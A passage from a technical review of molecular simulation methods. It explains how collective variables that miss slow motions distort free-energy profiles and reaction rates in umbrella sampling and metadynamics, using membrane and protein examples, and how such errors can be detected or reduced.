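Umbrella sampling gave a lower barrier, but its profile was also asymmetric. Its windows had started from snapshots of the metadynamics run, and in the central window arginine still touched only headgroups from the upper leaflet after 100 ns. Bootstrapping gave a statistical error estimate of about 3.6 kcal/mol, far less than the actual error. Bootstrapping resamples the existing data, so it cannot account for configurations that the run has not visited.

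A third calculation let neighbouring windows exchange their configurations. It produced a symmetric profile with a barrier of 12 kcal/mol, but only after the researchers restarted it from structures in which arginine touched both leaflets. The metadynamics barrier from the upper side was therefore too high by 29 kcal/mol, or about 45 kT at the simulated 320 K. Calculating only half of the metadynamics profile and mirroring it, as many studies do, would have given a barrier of about 22 kcal/mol and hidden the asymmetry.

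To check whether the configurations at the centre were real transition states, they took six from each method and started four unbiased trajectories from each. A true transition state should lead to either side about equally often. Three of the metadynamics configurations came from downward crossings and three from upward ones, and all 24 of their trajectories returned to the side where the crossing had started. Trajectories from the umbrella sampling configurations strongly favoured the upper side. Only the configurations from the third calculation led to both sides with similar frequency. Four trajectories per configuration give a crude estimate of the committor, but the metadynamics result is clear. Arginine was at the midpoint of z, but the membrane around it was still arranged as it had been at the start of the crossing.

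### When insertion depth is enough

The same study tested solutes for which z works well. A single water molecule gave a symmetric profile with a barrier of about 6.5 kcal/mol, and no headgroups followed it into the membrane.

A solute does not need a net charge to produce a large error, as long as it attracts the headgroups strongly enough. Simulations of three versions of the amino acid alanine showed this. None had a net charge, but they differed in dipole moment, which measures how far positive and negative charge are separated within a molecule. The dipole moment is zero for the side chain alone (methane), 4.0 debye for alanine with uncharged ends, and 14.4 debye for alanine with one positive and one negative end. Metadynamics and umbrella sampling gave nearly symmetric profiles that agreed with each other for the first two molecules. For alanine with charged ends, both methods gave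 asymmetric profiles, and lipids followed the molecule inwards as they had followed arginine. A sodium ion caused the same problem.

Bochicchio, Panizon and colleagues (2015), in *Calculating the free energy of transfer of small solutes*, also obtained good results with z alone. They simulated short, oily, uncharged pieces of polyethylene and polypropylene entering a POPC membrane. Metadynamics and umbrella sampling yielded the same profiles, both in a model that represented nearly every atom and in a coarse-grained model, which merges several atoms into one particle. Metadynamics needed less computation to reach a given statistical uncertainty. Both methods bias the same variable, so their agreement does not rule out a shared error, but one is less likely here because headgroups attract oily solutes only weakly. The solute's position still took longest to decorrelate in the headgroup region,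 where methylpropane had also caused problems.

The problem is worse for larger, more flexible molecules. Neale and Pomès report that indolicidin, a short antibacterial peptide, needed at least 4 µs of simulation per window. In one window, at a fixed distance above the membrane, the peptide stretched out and touched the headgroups only after 1 µs. This changed the average force in that window, so a shorter run would have given the wrong slope for the free-energy profile.

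### A wrong mechanism and a missed pore

A fully converged profile can still suggest the wrong mechanism. In the restrained simulations of methylpropane, the membrane has usually already enclosed the solute at a depth of 2.0 nm. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that the membrane extends outward to enclose the molecule.

Neale and colleagues tested this with ten simulations, each containing ten methylpropane molecules that could move freely between water and membrane. In 205 ns, 64 of the 100 molecules entered the membrane. Entry began after about 90 ns on average, but each molecule's distance from the membrane's centre then fell from 2.5 to 1.5 nm in only about 0.3 ns. The membrane was still dented when the molecules passed 2.0 nm and usually bulged only once they were within 1.8 nm.

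The restrained runs might have been trapped in the wrong state. To check this, Neale and colleagues took 20 snapshots from the free simulations with the solute near 2.0 nm and restrained the solute there. The membrane changed to the bulging state within about 10 ns in these runs too, so the restrained simulations had reached the right equilibrium. A solute that enters freely doesn't stay there long enough for the membrane to reach that equilibrium. The free energy profile along z is correct, but it describes an infinitely slow insertion and doesn't show the sequence of events in a real one, where the solute moves faster than the membrane can respond.

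Peptides made of nine arginines can carry other molecules into cells, and researchers want to know how they get through the membrane. Simulations using the usual variable, depth from the centre of all the lipids, missed one pathway. They predicted that the peptide crosses with a funnel on one side only. Neale and Pomès report that Huang and García instead tracked a single atom at the end of one arginine side chain and measured its depth relative only to the lipids within a radius of 0.5 nm.

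With the old variable, the peptide could reach depth zero while the far leaflet stayed in place. With the new one, lipids that followed the peptide inwards also shifted the local centre, so the peptide could reach depth zero only if lipids from the other side moved in too. The two funnels met and formed a water-filled pore, and the free energy of crossing was substantially lower than along the path without a pore. The old simulations had not sampled this lower-energy path because biasing the old variable did not push the far leaflet towards it.

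The new variable practically forces the second funnel to form, so the pore could be an artefact, but later evidence makes this less likely. *Insights into Translocation of Arginine-Rich Cell-Penetrating Peptides across a Model Membrane* used the weighted ensemble method, which adds no bias force. It runs many ordinary trajectories, copies those that make progress and adjusts their statistical weights to compensate. In these simulations, a nine-arginine peptide and the Tat peptide both crossed the membrane with the help of a water pore. A related study, *Translocation of a single Arg9 peptide across a DOPC/DOPG(4:1) model membrane*, warns that the starting structures can cause artefacts in umbrella sampling of such peptides.

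How these peptides open pores is less clear. In experiments, they cross model membranes efficiently only above a minimum concentration, which suggests that they cooperate. But Sun, Forsman and colleagues found little cooperation between peptides of eight arginines in lowering the barrier to pore formation, in *Effect of arginine-rich cell penetrating peptides on membrane pore formation and life-times*. They also used umbrella sampling, so their barriers could in principle contain the kind of error described here.

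### A competing hydrogen bond in the prion protein

Hidden barriers also cause large errors in simulations of a single protein. The prion protein causes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and related disorders when it misfolds. Its healthy form contains a small β-sheet made of two short strands held together by hydrogen bonds. The stability of this sheet may affect how easily the protein misfolds.

Paz and Abrams (2015), in *Free Energy and Hidden Barriers of the beta-Sheet Structure of Prion Protein*, calculated a free-energy profile for mouse prion protein along a variable that measures how many hydrogen bonds between the strands are intact. They compared well-tempered metadynamics with on-the-fly parameterization (OTFP), which later did well in their four-basin test. Both methods placed the minimum at the same value of this variable, but the metadynamics profiles were much noisier. They traced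 the noise to hidden barriers, to which metadynamics is especially sensitive because its bias depends on the history of the run.

OTFP also had large errors. *Polymorphism at 129 dictates metastable conformations of the human prion protein* (Paz, Vanden-Eijnden and Abrams, 2016) reports errors of more than 4 kcal/mol for 16 runs of 60 ns each. At 300 K, an error of 4 kcal/mol changes a relative population by a factor of about 800. The errors were largest at a shoulder in the profile where nearly all four of the bonds in the variable are intact. Paz and colleagues connect this shoulder with a fifth bond, which the variable does not include. This bond involves the side chain of a neighbouring amino acid and competes with the fourth bond in the sheet. The variable can reflect the loss of the fourth bond, but the bias does nothing to break the bond that has replaced it.

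This error was too large for the question Paz and colleagues wanted to answer. Whether people carry methionine or valine at position 129 of the protein affects their susceptibility to prion disease. In the later simulations of the human protein, the methionine version had an additional, partly opened state with about 20% of the population of the main state. That is a free-energy difference of only 1 kcal/mol, a quarter of the error in the older mouse profiles. To resolve this difference, the researchers had to combine OTFP with copies of the protein at higher temperatures. Three independent runs of the mouse protein with this combination agreed to well within 1 kcal/mol, and each took slightly less computation than the 16 older runs together.

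### Sampling error and force-field error

A simulation can also give wrong results because its force field, the formulas and parameters that define U(x), is inaccurate. Independent runs with the same force field should agree once the sampling is sufficient, so any disagreement between them comes from sampling error. If they agree with each other but not with experiment, the force field is the likely cause. The pairing of two helices from glycophorin A, a protein in the red blood cell membrane, shows why it matters to get the sampling right first.

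Earlier studies had used the distance between the two helices as the variable. Domański, Hedger and colleagues, in *Convergence and Sampling in Determining Free Energy Landscapes for Membrane Protein Association*, replaced it with a measure of how closely the contacts between the helices match those in the experimental structure:

D_RMS = √[(1/N) Σ (dᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ⁰)²]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between particle i of one helix and particle j of the other, and dᵢⱼ⁰ is the same distance in the experimental structure. The sum runs over the N pairs that are in contact in the experimental structure. If two helices have the wrong sides facing each other or lie at the wrong angle, the distance between them can be short even though D_RMS is large.

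In a coarse-grained model, the profile along D_RMS had four minima for the paired helices, separated by barriers. These states largely merged when mapped onto the distance, which makes them hard to distinguish by distance alone. Domański and colleagues ran one calculation with all windows starting from paired helices and another with all windows starting from separated ones. After about 6 µs, the two profiles agreed to within 0.6 kcal/mol. These results don't measure how large the error would have been if they had biased the distance instead.

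Because the sampling error was this small, Domański and colleagues could examine the force field. The experimental structure was not the most stable of the four states, and most of the paired helices were in other arrangements. The calculated dissociation constant was about 850 times the experimental value, which means the simulated helices bound too weakly. Domański and colleagues considered this error of roughly 4 kcal/mol acceptable for such a simple model.

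A mutation provided a stricter test. Replacing one small amino acid at the contact surface with the bulkier leucine weakens the pairing by 4.5 kcal/mol in experiments, but it left the calculated dissociation constant unchanged. In the calculations, the mutation destabilised the correct arrangement by about 1.2 kcal/mol, but the helices could still pair in the wrong ones. A profile along the distance would have shown all of these arrangements as a single valley of plausible depth, so the poor variable would have hidden a fault in the force field as well as a barrier. More detailed models do not automatically correct such faults. *Atomistic mechanism of transmembrane helix association*, a later all-atom study, used a force field whose protein-lipid interactions had been adjusted with glycophorin data.

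The distance was good enough when Domański and colleagues, in the same work, calculated how strongly the lipid cardiolipin binds to a mitochondrial transport protein. With exchanges between neighbouring windows, profiles from bound and unbound starting structures agreed to within about 0.25 kcal/mol after 5 µs. Without them, an error of about 2 kT remained after 7 µs. They also kept the lipid on a straight line towards its binding site, which limited the ways it could approach.

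In membrane simulations, the two kinds of error are harder to separate because the force field also determines which hidden states exist. Neale and Pomès describe simulations in which Huang and García pulled a lipid's headgroup to the centre of a bilayer. To save time, simulation programs ignore weak attractions between atoms farther apart than a cutoff distance. With a cutoff of 0.9 nm, a pore formed through the whole membrane, but with a cutoff of 1.0 nm or more, only one surface caved in. Membrane size also matters. For methylguanidinium, a smaller relative of the arginine analogue, increasing the number of lipids per leaflet from 32 to 144 halved the central barrier, an effect that more sampling of the smaller system would not have revealed.

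Simulation results can agree with experiment even when sampling is poor. The 2008 results for methylpropane contained an error of 1 kcal/mol, yet they agreed reasonably well with measurements of its transfer from water into an oily liquid. Neale and colleagues suggest that the experimental values vary too much to reveal errors of this size.

### Current practice

Computers are now fast enough for much longer windows, but Feddersen and Biggin (2026) found in *Umbrella Sampling Workflows for Fast-Converging PMF Calculations without Artificial WHAM Constraints* that the standard procedure still often fails. They studied eight compounds, from benzene to the antidepressants paroxetine and sertraline, in a pure POPC membrane and in one with 30% cholesterol. They compared ten workflows for each of the 16 combinations of compound and membrane, with 76 windows of 100 ns each. The benchmark took about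 730 µs of simulation in total.

A profile counted as converged if its two halves differed by less than 1 kcal/mol on average and the free energy of the water on both sides of the membrane agreed to within 1 kcal/mol. This limit is fairly generous, since an error of 1 kcal/mol changes a partition coefficient by a factor of five. The test is also necessary but not sufficient, because an error that is equal on both sides would pass.

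In the usual workflow, a researcher pulls the molecule through the membrane, starts the windows from snapshots of this trajectory and joins the results with WHAM. Benzene converged within 20 ns per window, but 4 of the 16 combinations of molecule and membrane had not converged after 100 ns: the steroid fluocinolone acetonide in both membranes, the antipsychotic chlorpromazine in pure POPC and paroxetine in the membrane with cholesterol. All four converged when Feddersen and Biggin inserted the molecule separately at each depth instead of pulling it there. The pulled structures evidently still depended on the direction of pulling, as in the arginine simulations.

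Many researchers instruct WHAM to make the profile symmetric, which removes the visible symptom. To measure the effect, Feddersen and Biggin applied this constraint to three independent sets of windows of only 10 ns each, which they regard as typical of many studies. It made little difference for benzene. For chlorpromazine in pure POPC, the average logarithm of the partition coefficient was 6.7, compared with 5.5 from the converged profiles. For fluocinolone acetonide in the membrane with cholesterol, it was 2.6 instead of 3.8. The partition coefficient was therefore about 16 times too high in the first case and about 16 times too low in the second, although both profiles looked regular.

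Errors of this size can hide the effect that a study is meant to measure. Experiments show that cholesterol makes all eight compounds less soluble in the membrane, by 0.1 to 0.6 logarithmic units. The converged profiles reproduced this reduction for every compound. With the forced symmetry, the reduction was statistically significant for only one compound. For fluocinolone acetonide, the calculated reduction was 1.6 units, a factor of about 40 instead of 3.

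Every combination converged within 20 ns per window in at least one of the ten workflows, so the necessary computation is feasible, but no single workflow was best for all of them. Feddersen and Biggin simulated every compound in its uncharged form, although some can carry a charge at physiological pH. The benchmark therefore leaves out charged solutes, which caused the largest errors in the earlier membrane studies.

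## How can one tell that a slow variable is missing?

Researchers found the membrane errors described above because they ran far more simulation than usual, or because a membrane has two identical sides whose profiles must match. Most projects have neither advantage, so a researcher has to judge from a few runs of ordinary length whether the collective variable leaves out a slow motion. Several tests help, but most detect a hidden barrier only after at least one simulation has crossed it.

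### The trajectory of the biased variable

The simplest test is to plot the CV against time. PLUMED's *Belfast tutorial* includes a run of alanine dipeptide in vacuum with well-tempered metadynamics on ψ alone. For the first 3 ns, the run shows the usual signs of convergence, with ψ diffusing freely and the Gaussians becoming very small. Then ψ suddenly stays in one small region because φ has just jumped from one basin to another, as a plot of φ shows.

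A user who had stopped the run after 2.5 ns would have had no reason to doubt that it had converged. According to PLUMED, small Gaussians and free diffusion are therefore necessary but not sufficient for convergence, and the run should also show several transitions of φ.

A CV can also get stuck for a harmless reason, when the system enters a new basin that the bias has not filled yet. In well-tempered metadynamics, the height of the Gaussians helps distinguish the two cases. In another exercise, with both φ and ψ biased, the molecule left its first basin after 0.8 ns, and the Gaussians returned to their full height because the new region had no bias. After a hidden crossing, the CV is at already biased values, so the Gaussians stay small even though the system is in a new state.

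Hysteresis is another sign, but it also appears only after the hidden variable has changed at least once. The plot therefore reveals barriers that the run crosses occasionally, but not those it never crosses.

Many researchers also count round trips between the end states. According to *Re: Error Analysis in Metadynamics*, a post on the mailing list of the simulation program NAMD, an error estimate is meaningful only if the CV has visited all states repeatedly. A run without round trips fails this test, but even many round trips don't guarantee a correct result. In the earlier example with a hidden barrier of 15 kT, a 100 ns run went from one end of s to the other about a thousand times but had only a 3% chance of crossing the barrier along y.

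### Why a small error bar is no protection

The thousand passages in that example make about 500 round trips, so by the rough formula √(2/N) kT the statistical error is about 0.06 kT. With the free energies tabulated earlier, a run that never leaves state 0 would give a difference of 4.00 ± 0.06 kT between A and B. The correct value is 0.95 kT, so the error is about 50 times the error bar. A run ten times as long that still never left state 0 would shrink the error bar to 0.02 kT and leave the error at 3.05 kT.

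The reason is that the variance of such an estimate has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a hidden state + variance between hidden states

If half of a large number of runs start in state 0 and half in state 1, their results cluster around 4 and −5 kT, with an overall standard deviation of 4.5 kT. A single trapped run contains information only about the variance within its own hidden state. Comparing blocks of that run does not help, because they all come from the same state.

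More elaborate error estimates have the same limitation. *Estimating Free-Energy Surfaces and Their Convergence from Multiple, Independent Static and History-Dependent ...* (Bjola and Salvalaglio, 2024) proposes a measure that a program can update during the run. It is the standard error of the mean force, averaged over the region explored so far and divided by the fraction of CV space that this region covers. A precise estimate over a small region therefore gets a poor score. In a one-dimensional test, the error in the mean force fell steadily until the system entered a new valley after about 1.7 million steps, and then the error jumped. The measure closely followed the true error for this model and for alanine dipeptide.

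In both tests, however, the variables described every slow motion. Bjola and Salvalaglio point out that the mean force is undefined at values of s that the run has not visited. Dividing by the explored fraction compensates for this. No similar correction exists for a state that the run has missed at values of s it has already covered. The explored fraction can reach 100% even when the run has missed half of the hidden states.

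Good overlap between umbrella windows does not rule out a missing slow variable. *Optimization of an in Silico Protocol Using Probe Permeabilities to Identify Membrane Pan-Assay Interference Compounds* describes 600 ns simulations of a small probe molecule in a pure POPC membrane, with 37 windows 0.1 nm apart. All neighbouring histograms overlapped well, and the problem became apparent only when the simulations were repeated and the free-energy profiles from some of the separate replicates differed substantially.

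### Drift and different starting points

To test for drift, a researcher discards more and more of the early part of each simulation and checks whether the result changes. Suppose that some windows start in the wrong hidden state and leave it after an average time τ. If τ is 50 ns, 86% of them leave within 100 ns and the profile drifts visibly. If τ is 3.3 µs, only 3% leave in that time, or about one window in 30, which is easy to mistake for noise. The test is therefore most sensitive to errors that the simulation is already correcting. The arginine analogue in the previous section showed both behaviours, with a long drift overall but none at the centre of the membrane.

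Starting runs from different structures can reveal much slower motions, because no run has to cross the barrier if some begin on each side. Neale and Pomès describe such a test by Paloncýová and colleagues for coumarin, a small organic molecule, in a membrane. When the starting structures came from unrestrained simulations, two ways of holding the molecule at each depth gave statistically indistinguishable profiles. When they came from a simulation that had pulled the molecule, the binding free energy was wrong by about 1 kcal/mol, or 15%, and 50 ns per window did not remove the error.

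The starting structures have to differ in the slow variable. For the arginine analogue near the centre of a POPC membrane, Neale and Pomès found that where the defect formed depended more on the initial shape of the membrane than on the initial orientation of the solute. Runs that started with different solute orientations but the same membrane structure could therefore agree well and still all contain the same error.

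One can vary the starting configurations systematically by preparing one set of windows while pulling the molecule into the membrane and another while pulling it out. Where the two profiles have different slopes, some motion has not relaxed, so the comparison also shows roughly where the hidden barrier is. Pearlman and Kollman had used the same idea for calculations that gradually transform one molecule into another.

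Pulling a molecule into the membrane and pulling it out are not equally reliable ways to prepare windows. Filipe and colleagues studied fluorescently labelled fatty amines, long molecules that must turn over as they enter the membrane. Errors disappeared sooner in windows prepared by pulling these molecules out than in those prepared by pulling them in. For the peptide indolicidin, pulling inwards favoured the unbound state on a timescale of 25 ns per window. Agreement between the two directions is reassuring only if at least one of them triggers the slow motion. If neither does, as could happen with the water pore that helps nine-arginine peptides cross the membrane, both sets of windows miss the same state.

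Changing the CV can also help reveal a missing slow variable. Neale and Pomès cite simulations of a membrane dye by Hinner and colleagues. When the restraint acted on the dye's acidic headgroup, the profile converged quickly near the centre of the membrane but very slowly at the surface. When it acted on the middle of the molecule, convergence was intermediate in both places. The free-energy difference between two well-separated states hardly depends on the CV, so if two calculations give different values for it, at least one has not converged.

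### When exchange between windows hides the error

Many programs let neighbouring umbrella windows swap configurations during the run, a form of replica exchange that the next section discusses as a remedy. Each copy of the system, or replica, then wanders from window to window. The program accepts a swap between windows i and j with the probability

min{1, exp(−[Vᵢ(sⱼ) + Vⱼ(sᵢ) − Vᵢ(sᵢ) − Vⱼ(sⱼ)]/kT)}

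where sᵢ and sⱼ are the CV values of the two replicas before the swap. The energies U(x) cancel, so the rule depends only on s. A swap moves a replica along s but does not change its hidden state.

This can make a wrong profile look right. Take the earlier example in which the windows on A's side start in state 0 and those on B's side in state 1, with each state's profile a straight line. Across the full range, the slope is +4 kT for a replica in state 0 and −5 kT for one in state 1. If a share x of the replicas is in state 1, the calculated difference between A and B is

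4(1 − x) − 5x = 4 − 9x

in units of kT. At equilibrium x is 0.34, which gives the correct 0.95. With half the replicas in each state, the result is −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 however often the replicas swap places, because x cannot change until a replica crosses the hidden barrier.

Without exchange, an abrupt change in slope from +4 to −5 between two neighbouring windows hints at the missing variable. Any variable that distinguishes the hidden states also changes abruptly there. Exchange spreads these changes over about half the range. The windows near the middle then contain both states in gradually changing proportions, so the profile bends smoothly and the histograms agree. Within a single window, y appears to switch back and forth frequently, but only because different replicas keep arriving. The converged profile has the same smooth shape, but its maximum is in a different place.

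In practice, the replicas cross some hidden barriers, and exchange then speeds up convergence. But the result can still depend on the starting structures for a long time, as it did in the arginine simulations described earlier.

A metadynamics run is more likely to reveal the problem. A single molecule keeps its hidden state as it moves along the whole range of s, and when that state changes, the accumulated bias no longer fits. The CV then sticks, or the results for the two directions differ, as they did for arginine. Neale and Pomès note that metadynamics should produce a true random walk along the CV if there are no hidden barriers, so poor mobility in one region suggests a hidden barrier there. As of their 2016 review, they knew of no study that had used metadynamics to locate hidden barriers this way.

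### The transmission factor

The same reasoning works for exchange between windows if the researcher follows the replicas instead of the windows. Neale and coworkers (2013) quantified it with the transmission factor in *Accelerating Convergence in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Solutes in Lipid Membranes*. This factor is the flow of replicas that pass all the way through a region of the CV, divided by the flow of replicas that enter it.

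In an ideal random walk, a replica is equally likely to step either way, so one that enters a region of n windows leaves on the far side with probability 1/(n + 1), or one in five for four windows. If a hidden slow variable has to change within the region, most replicas turn back because they are in the wrong state for the windows beyond, and the fraction that crosses falls well below the ideal value.

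The factor also indicates how slow the hidden motion is. As a rough example, suppose the motion changes once every 500 ns on average and a visit to the region lasts 1 ns. About one visit in 500 includes a change. Four replica windows of 200 ns contain 800 such visits in total, enough for one or two changes, so together they can give a first estimate of a relaxation time longer than any single run. If no replica changes, they give only a lower limit on that time.

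For the arginine analogue, the factor revealed hidden barriers at the surface of the membrane and at its centre. Some relaxation times estimated from it were longer than the simulations. Neale and coworkers then extended the simulations and found that the predictions were accurate, which to their knowledge nobody had achieved before.

This is one of the few tests that do not require guessing the missing variable. It shows the depth at which something is slow, but does not identify the slow variable. It also depends on replicas attempting to pass between regions with different hidden states. If all replicas start in state 0 and stay there, they move freely along s and the transmission factor looks normal.

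### Looking for the motion itself

Once a region is under suspicion, a researcher can calculate other quantities from the stored trajectory and plot each against the CV. Neale and Pomès suggest looking for a sharp or oscillating dependence. For example, the membrane around methylpropane changes abruptly from a dent to a bulge within 0.1 nm. A sharp change does not prove that there is a barrier, because fast motions can also change sharply. The test can also miss a slow motion that changes only gradually along the CV.

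Two peaks in the distribution of such a quantity at a fixed value of s are stronger evidence. *Erroneous Reduction of Energy Barriers By One-Dimensional Potentials of Mean Force* describes a system with two stable membrane deformations near the top of the barrier. Averaging over them lowered the apparent barrier, and the real barrier appeared only when membrane deformation was used as a second variable. Two peaks can be seen only if the simulations have sampled both and the researcher has chosen to plot that quantity.

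The committor test, which exposed the false transition states of arginine in the membrane, directly checks the supposed top of the barrier. About half of the unbiased trajectories started from a true transition state should reach A before B.

The fraction has to be close to one half for each individual configuration. In the arginine test, the trajectories from the metadynamics configurations split evenly between the two sides in total, but all four from any one configuration ended on the same side. With four trajectories, the standard error of the fraction is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 trajectories per configuration, which requires a lot of computing time if the molecule is slow to settle into A or B.

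The committor test detects a CV that puts the transition state in the wrong place, even if the free-energy profile is smooth. Configurations that pass the test belong to a real transition state, but the simulation may have missed another route with a lower barrier.

### Reaction rates from biased simulations

Reaction rates are even harder to validate. Wang, Valsson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Frequency adaptive metadynamics for the calculation of rare-event kinetics* that rates, unlike free-energy differences, depend on the route between two states. A bias can therefore distort a rate even when it would leave the free energies correct.

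Infrequent metadynamics, which Tiwary and Parrinello introduced in 2013, measures how long a biased molecule takes to escape from state A and converts this into the time it would have taken without the bias. In transition state theory, the escape rate is proportional to Z‡/Z_A, where Z_A is the sum of the Boltzmann weights of all configurations in A and Z‡ is the same sum for the transition state. If the bias is zero at the transition state, it changes only Z_A, and the escape becomes faster by the acceleration factor

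α = Z_A / Z_A,V = ⟨exp(V/kT)⟩_V

where Z_A,V is the sum with the bias included and the average covers the time the biased molecule spends in A. Multiplying the observed escape time by α gives the unbiased time.

*Assessing models of force-dependent unbinding rates via infrequent metadynamics* (2021) lists three conditions for this: transitions must be rare but each crossing brief, the CV must be a good reaction coordinate, and the program must add Gaussians so infrequently that none is added during a crossing.

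A hidden barrier violates the second condition, because some configurations in A then have the same s as the transition state and the bias raises both. If it raises both by 5 kT, the molecule escapes no faster than before, but the formula gives α = exp(5) ≈ 148, so the calculated time is 148 times too long. *Nucleation rates from small scale atomistic simulations and transition state theory* (2021) describes the same error, in which a missing slow motion makes the bias overfill the starting state and the predicted rate is too low. In that study, a possibly suboptimal variable did little harm. The rates were at most about twice as high as those from infrequent metadynamics and always within the error bars.

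Since the true rate is usually unknown, researchers need an internal check. Salvalaglio, Tiwary and Parrinello proposed using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in 2014. Waiting times for a rare event at a constant rate follow an exponential distribution, so the probability of escape by time t is 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ is the mean waiting time. The test measures the largest vertical distance between this curve and the cumulative distribution of the rescaled times from many runs. Researchers reject the result if chance would produce a distance at least this large less than 5% of the time. Confidence in the test was high at first. *The role of water and steric constraints in the kinetics of cavity-ligand unbinding* (2015) describes it as a quantitative measure of how precisely the method's assumptions hold.

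Dickson disputed this in 2018, in *Erroneous Rates and False Statistical Confirmations from Infrequent Metadynamics*. The paper treats such errors as violations of hyperdynamics, the older method by Voter on which infrequent metadynamics builds. Hyperdynamics requires the bias to be zero at the transition states. In 2020, Dickson, Peters and others followed up with a study of "fluxional" reactants, which keep changing between different forms before they react.

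The example above shows how a false confirmation can arise. Under a static bias, the escape times are exponentially distributed even if the CV is poor, because escape is still a rare event with a constant rate. Multiplying all the times by 148 stretches the distribution but leaves it exponential, so a test that examines only the shape of the distribution does not detect the error in its scale.

Pal and colleagues measured how often the test passes wrong estimates, using a protein unfolding benchmark for which they knew the true rate. Under static or nearly static biases, 82 of the standard estimates were wrong by more than a factor of 2.7, and the test rejected only 4 of them.

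A growing bias, by contrast, distorts the shape of the distribution of escape times. A molecule that waits longer accumulates more wasted bias, so its time gets a larger correction than that of a molecule that escapes early. The test rejected 334 of the 352 inaccurate estimates from well-tempered metadynamics, but it also rejected 28 to 44% of the accurate estimates for the three better variables. It became more reliable when the program added Gaussians less often.

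These results come from large sets of runs. The distance needed to reject an exponential distribution is roughly 1.36/√N, which is 0.07 for 400 runs but 0.30 for 20. With 20 runs, the distribution can differ considerably from an exponential and still pass.

### Estimating how much of the bias is useful

Later methods try to correct the rate instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Transition rates, survival probabilities, and quality of bias from time-dependent biased simulations* (2021) uses Kramers' theory of barrier crossing to fit escape times under a growing bias. The fit also measures how efficiently the bias speeds up transitions compared with an ideal bias. Hocky and coworkers (2024) developed this into the estimator that Pal and colleagues use, in which a fraction q of the bias promotes escape, with infrequent metadynamics as the special case q = 1.

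Blumer, Reuveni and Hirshberg (2024), in *Short-Time Infrequent Metadynamics for Improved Kinetics Inference*, estimate the escape rate from short trajectories, which are enough if escapes occur at a constant rate. A molecule that escapes early has also received less bias, so its escape time needs a smaller correction.

For a static bias, one set of runs cannot separate q from the unbiased rate, but several sets with biases of different strengths can. When the logarithm of the observed escape rate is plotted against the logarithm of the acceleration factor α, the slope is approximately q. If q were 1, a stronger bias that raised ln α by 2 would make escapes 7.4 times as frequent. Pal and colleagues used the distance between the chain ends as the variable and found a slope of about 0.4, so the same rise in ln α would make escapes only 2.2 times as frequent. Fitting q reduced the error in the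 rate from a factor of ten to about 25%.

The slope is also a general test for missing variables. Pal and colleagues suggest running a few short simulations with each candidate CV at two bias strengths, both well below the barrier, and comparing the slopes before choosing a CV. A slope near one means the bias lowers the barrier that limits the escape. A slope well below one means much of the bias does not lower that barrier, but it doesn't show which motion is missing.

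Adding Gaussians too quickly also lowers the fitted q. In 33 cases the fit was inaccurate even though the bias had left at least 2 kT of the barrier, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of the fit flagged only two. Repeating the calculation with a different deposition rate is a better check, because q should hardly change if it reflects the quality of the variable. For the three better variables, q rose by 30 to 55% when the interval between Gaussians increased from 10 ps to 1 ns. If the bias is static, a curved plot of rates, instead of a straight one, is a sign that the bias has overfilled the basin.

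Pal and colleagues tested this on a protein with one main barrier. They leave open whether a single q is enough when a molecule must cross several barriers in succession. The method also analyses only escapes that happened, so it gives no information about an exit that no run has taken.

### States that leave no trace

A test that uses only a simulation's trajectory cannot determine whether there is a deep energy valley in a region the simulation never entered. Two molecules could have identical energies everywhere except in a region behind a high barrier, where only one has a deep valley. A simulation that never enters that region computes the same forces for both molecules and, with the same random numbers, produces the same trajectory, so the test must give the same result for both.

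Running more simulation without seeing a crossing only raises the lower limit on the barrier height. Suppose that ten runs of 100 ns, 1 µs in total, show no crossing. With 95% confidence, the average wait for a crossing is then longer than about a third of a microsecond, which corresponds to a barrier above 12.7 kT if the system attempts a crossing once per picosecond. This result is compatible with a barrier of 13 kT, a barrier of 30 kT, or no hidden state.

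The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as an experimental structure, a symmetry of the system or a chemist's suspicion. In PLUMED's exercise, plotting φ quickly identifies the missing variable because researchers already know that φ is slow in alanine dipeptide. The pore that helps nine-arginine peptides through a membrane appeared only after Huang and García chose a variable that draws in lipids from both leaflets. To test a guess, a researcher can add the suspected variable to the bias or start new runs on the far side of the suspected barrier. If the converged profile then changes by more than its error bar, the old variable left out a slow motion. If the profile stays the same, the test rules out only that guess.

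## Can sampling be repaired without knowing the missing variable?

A researcher can speed up a molecule's slow motions without identifying them. The most direct way is to heat the molecule, which makes every energy barrier easier to cross. Other methods bias many variables in separate copies of the system, bias a force that depends on the surroundings, or restart runs that make no progress. Each works only for certain hidden barriers, and most need several simulations at once.

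### Heating every motion

Parallel tempering simulates several copies of the system at different temperatures. The hidden barrier in the earlier example is about 9 kcal/mol, or 15 kT at 300 K. At 600 K, kT is twice as large, so the same 9 kcal/mol is only 7.5 kT, and the average wait for a crossing falls from 3.3 µs to 1.8 ns. A copy that runs for 100 ns at 600 K would cross the barrier about 55 times.

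The populations at 600 K are wrong for a molecule at 300 K, so the hot copies serve only to supply new configurations. Hénin and colleagues describe how to combine this with metadynamics:

1. Each copy i runs at its own temperature Tᵢ and builds its own bias Vᵢ(s) along the same collective variable.
2. At regular intervals, the program proposes that two copies with neighbouring temperatures swap configurations.
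3. It accepts the swap with probability min{1, exp(Δ)}, where

Δ = (1/kTᵢ − 1/kTⱼ)[U(xᵢ) − U(xⱼ)] + [Vᵢ(sᵢ) − Vᵢ(sⱼ)]/kTᵢ + [Vⱼ(sⱼ) − Vⱼ(sᵢ)]/kTⱼ

4. The researcher calculates the free-energy profile from the copy at the temperature of interest.

The first term in the swap acceptance rule depends on the difference in potential energy between the two configurations. A configuration from a hot copy usually has a high energy, and this term limits how often it enters the cold copy to what the Boltzmann distribution at the lower temperature allows. With enough swaps, the cold copy therefore contains both hidden states in their correct proportions for 300 K, even if it never crossed the barrier itself.

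Abrams and Bussi describe a test on a small hairpin, a piece of protein chain that folds back on itself. The test biased the radius of gyration and the number of hydrogen bonds, the same pair of variables that hid a stable state of alanine dipeptide in Zhang and Chen's test. With parallel tempering added to the bias, the hairpin folded and unfolded reversibly. The combination also worked better than parallel tempering alone, which rarely visits the less stable state and so has difficulty measuring free-energy differences of more than a few kT.

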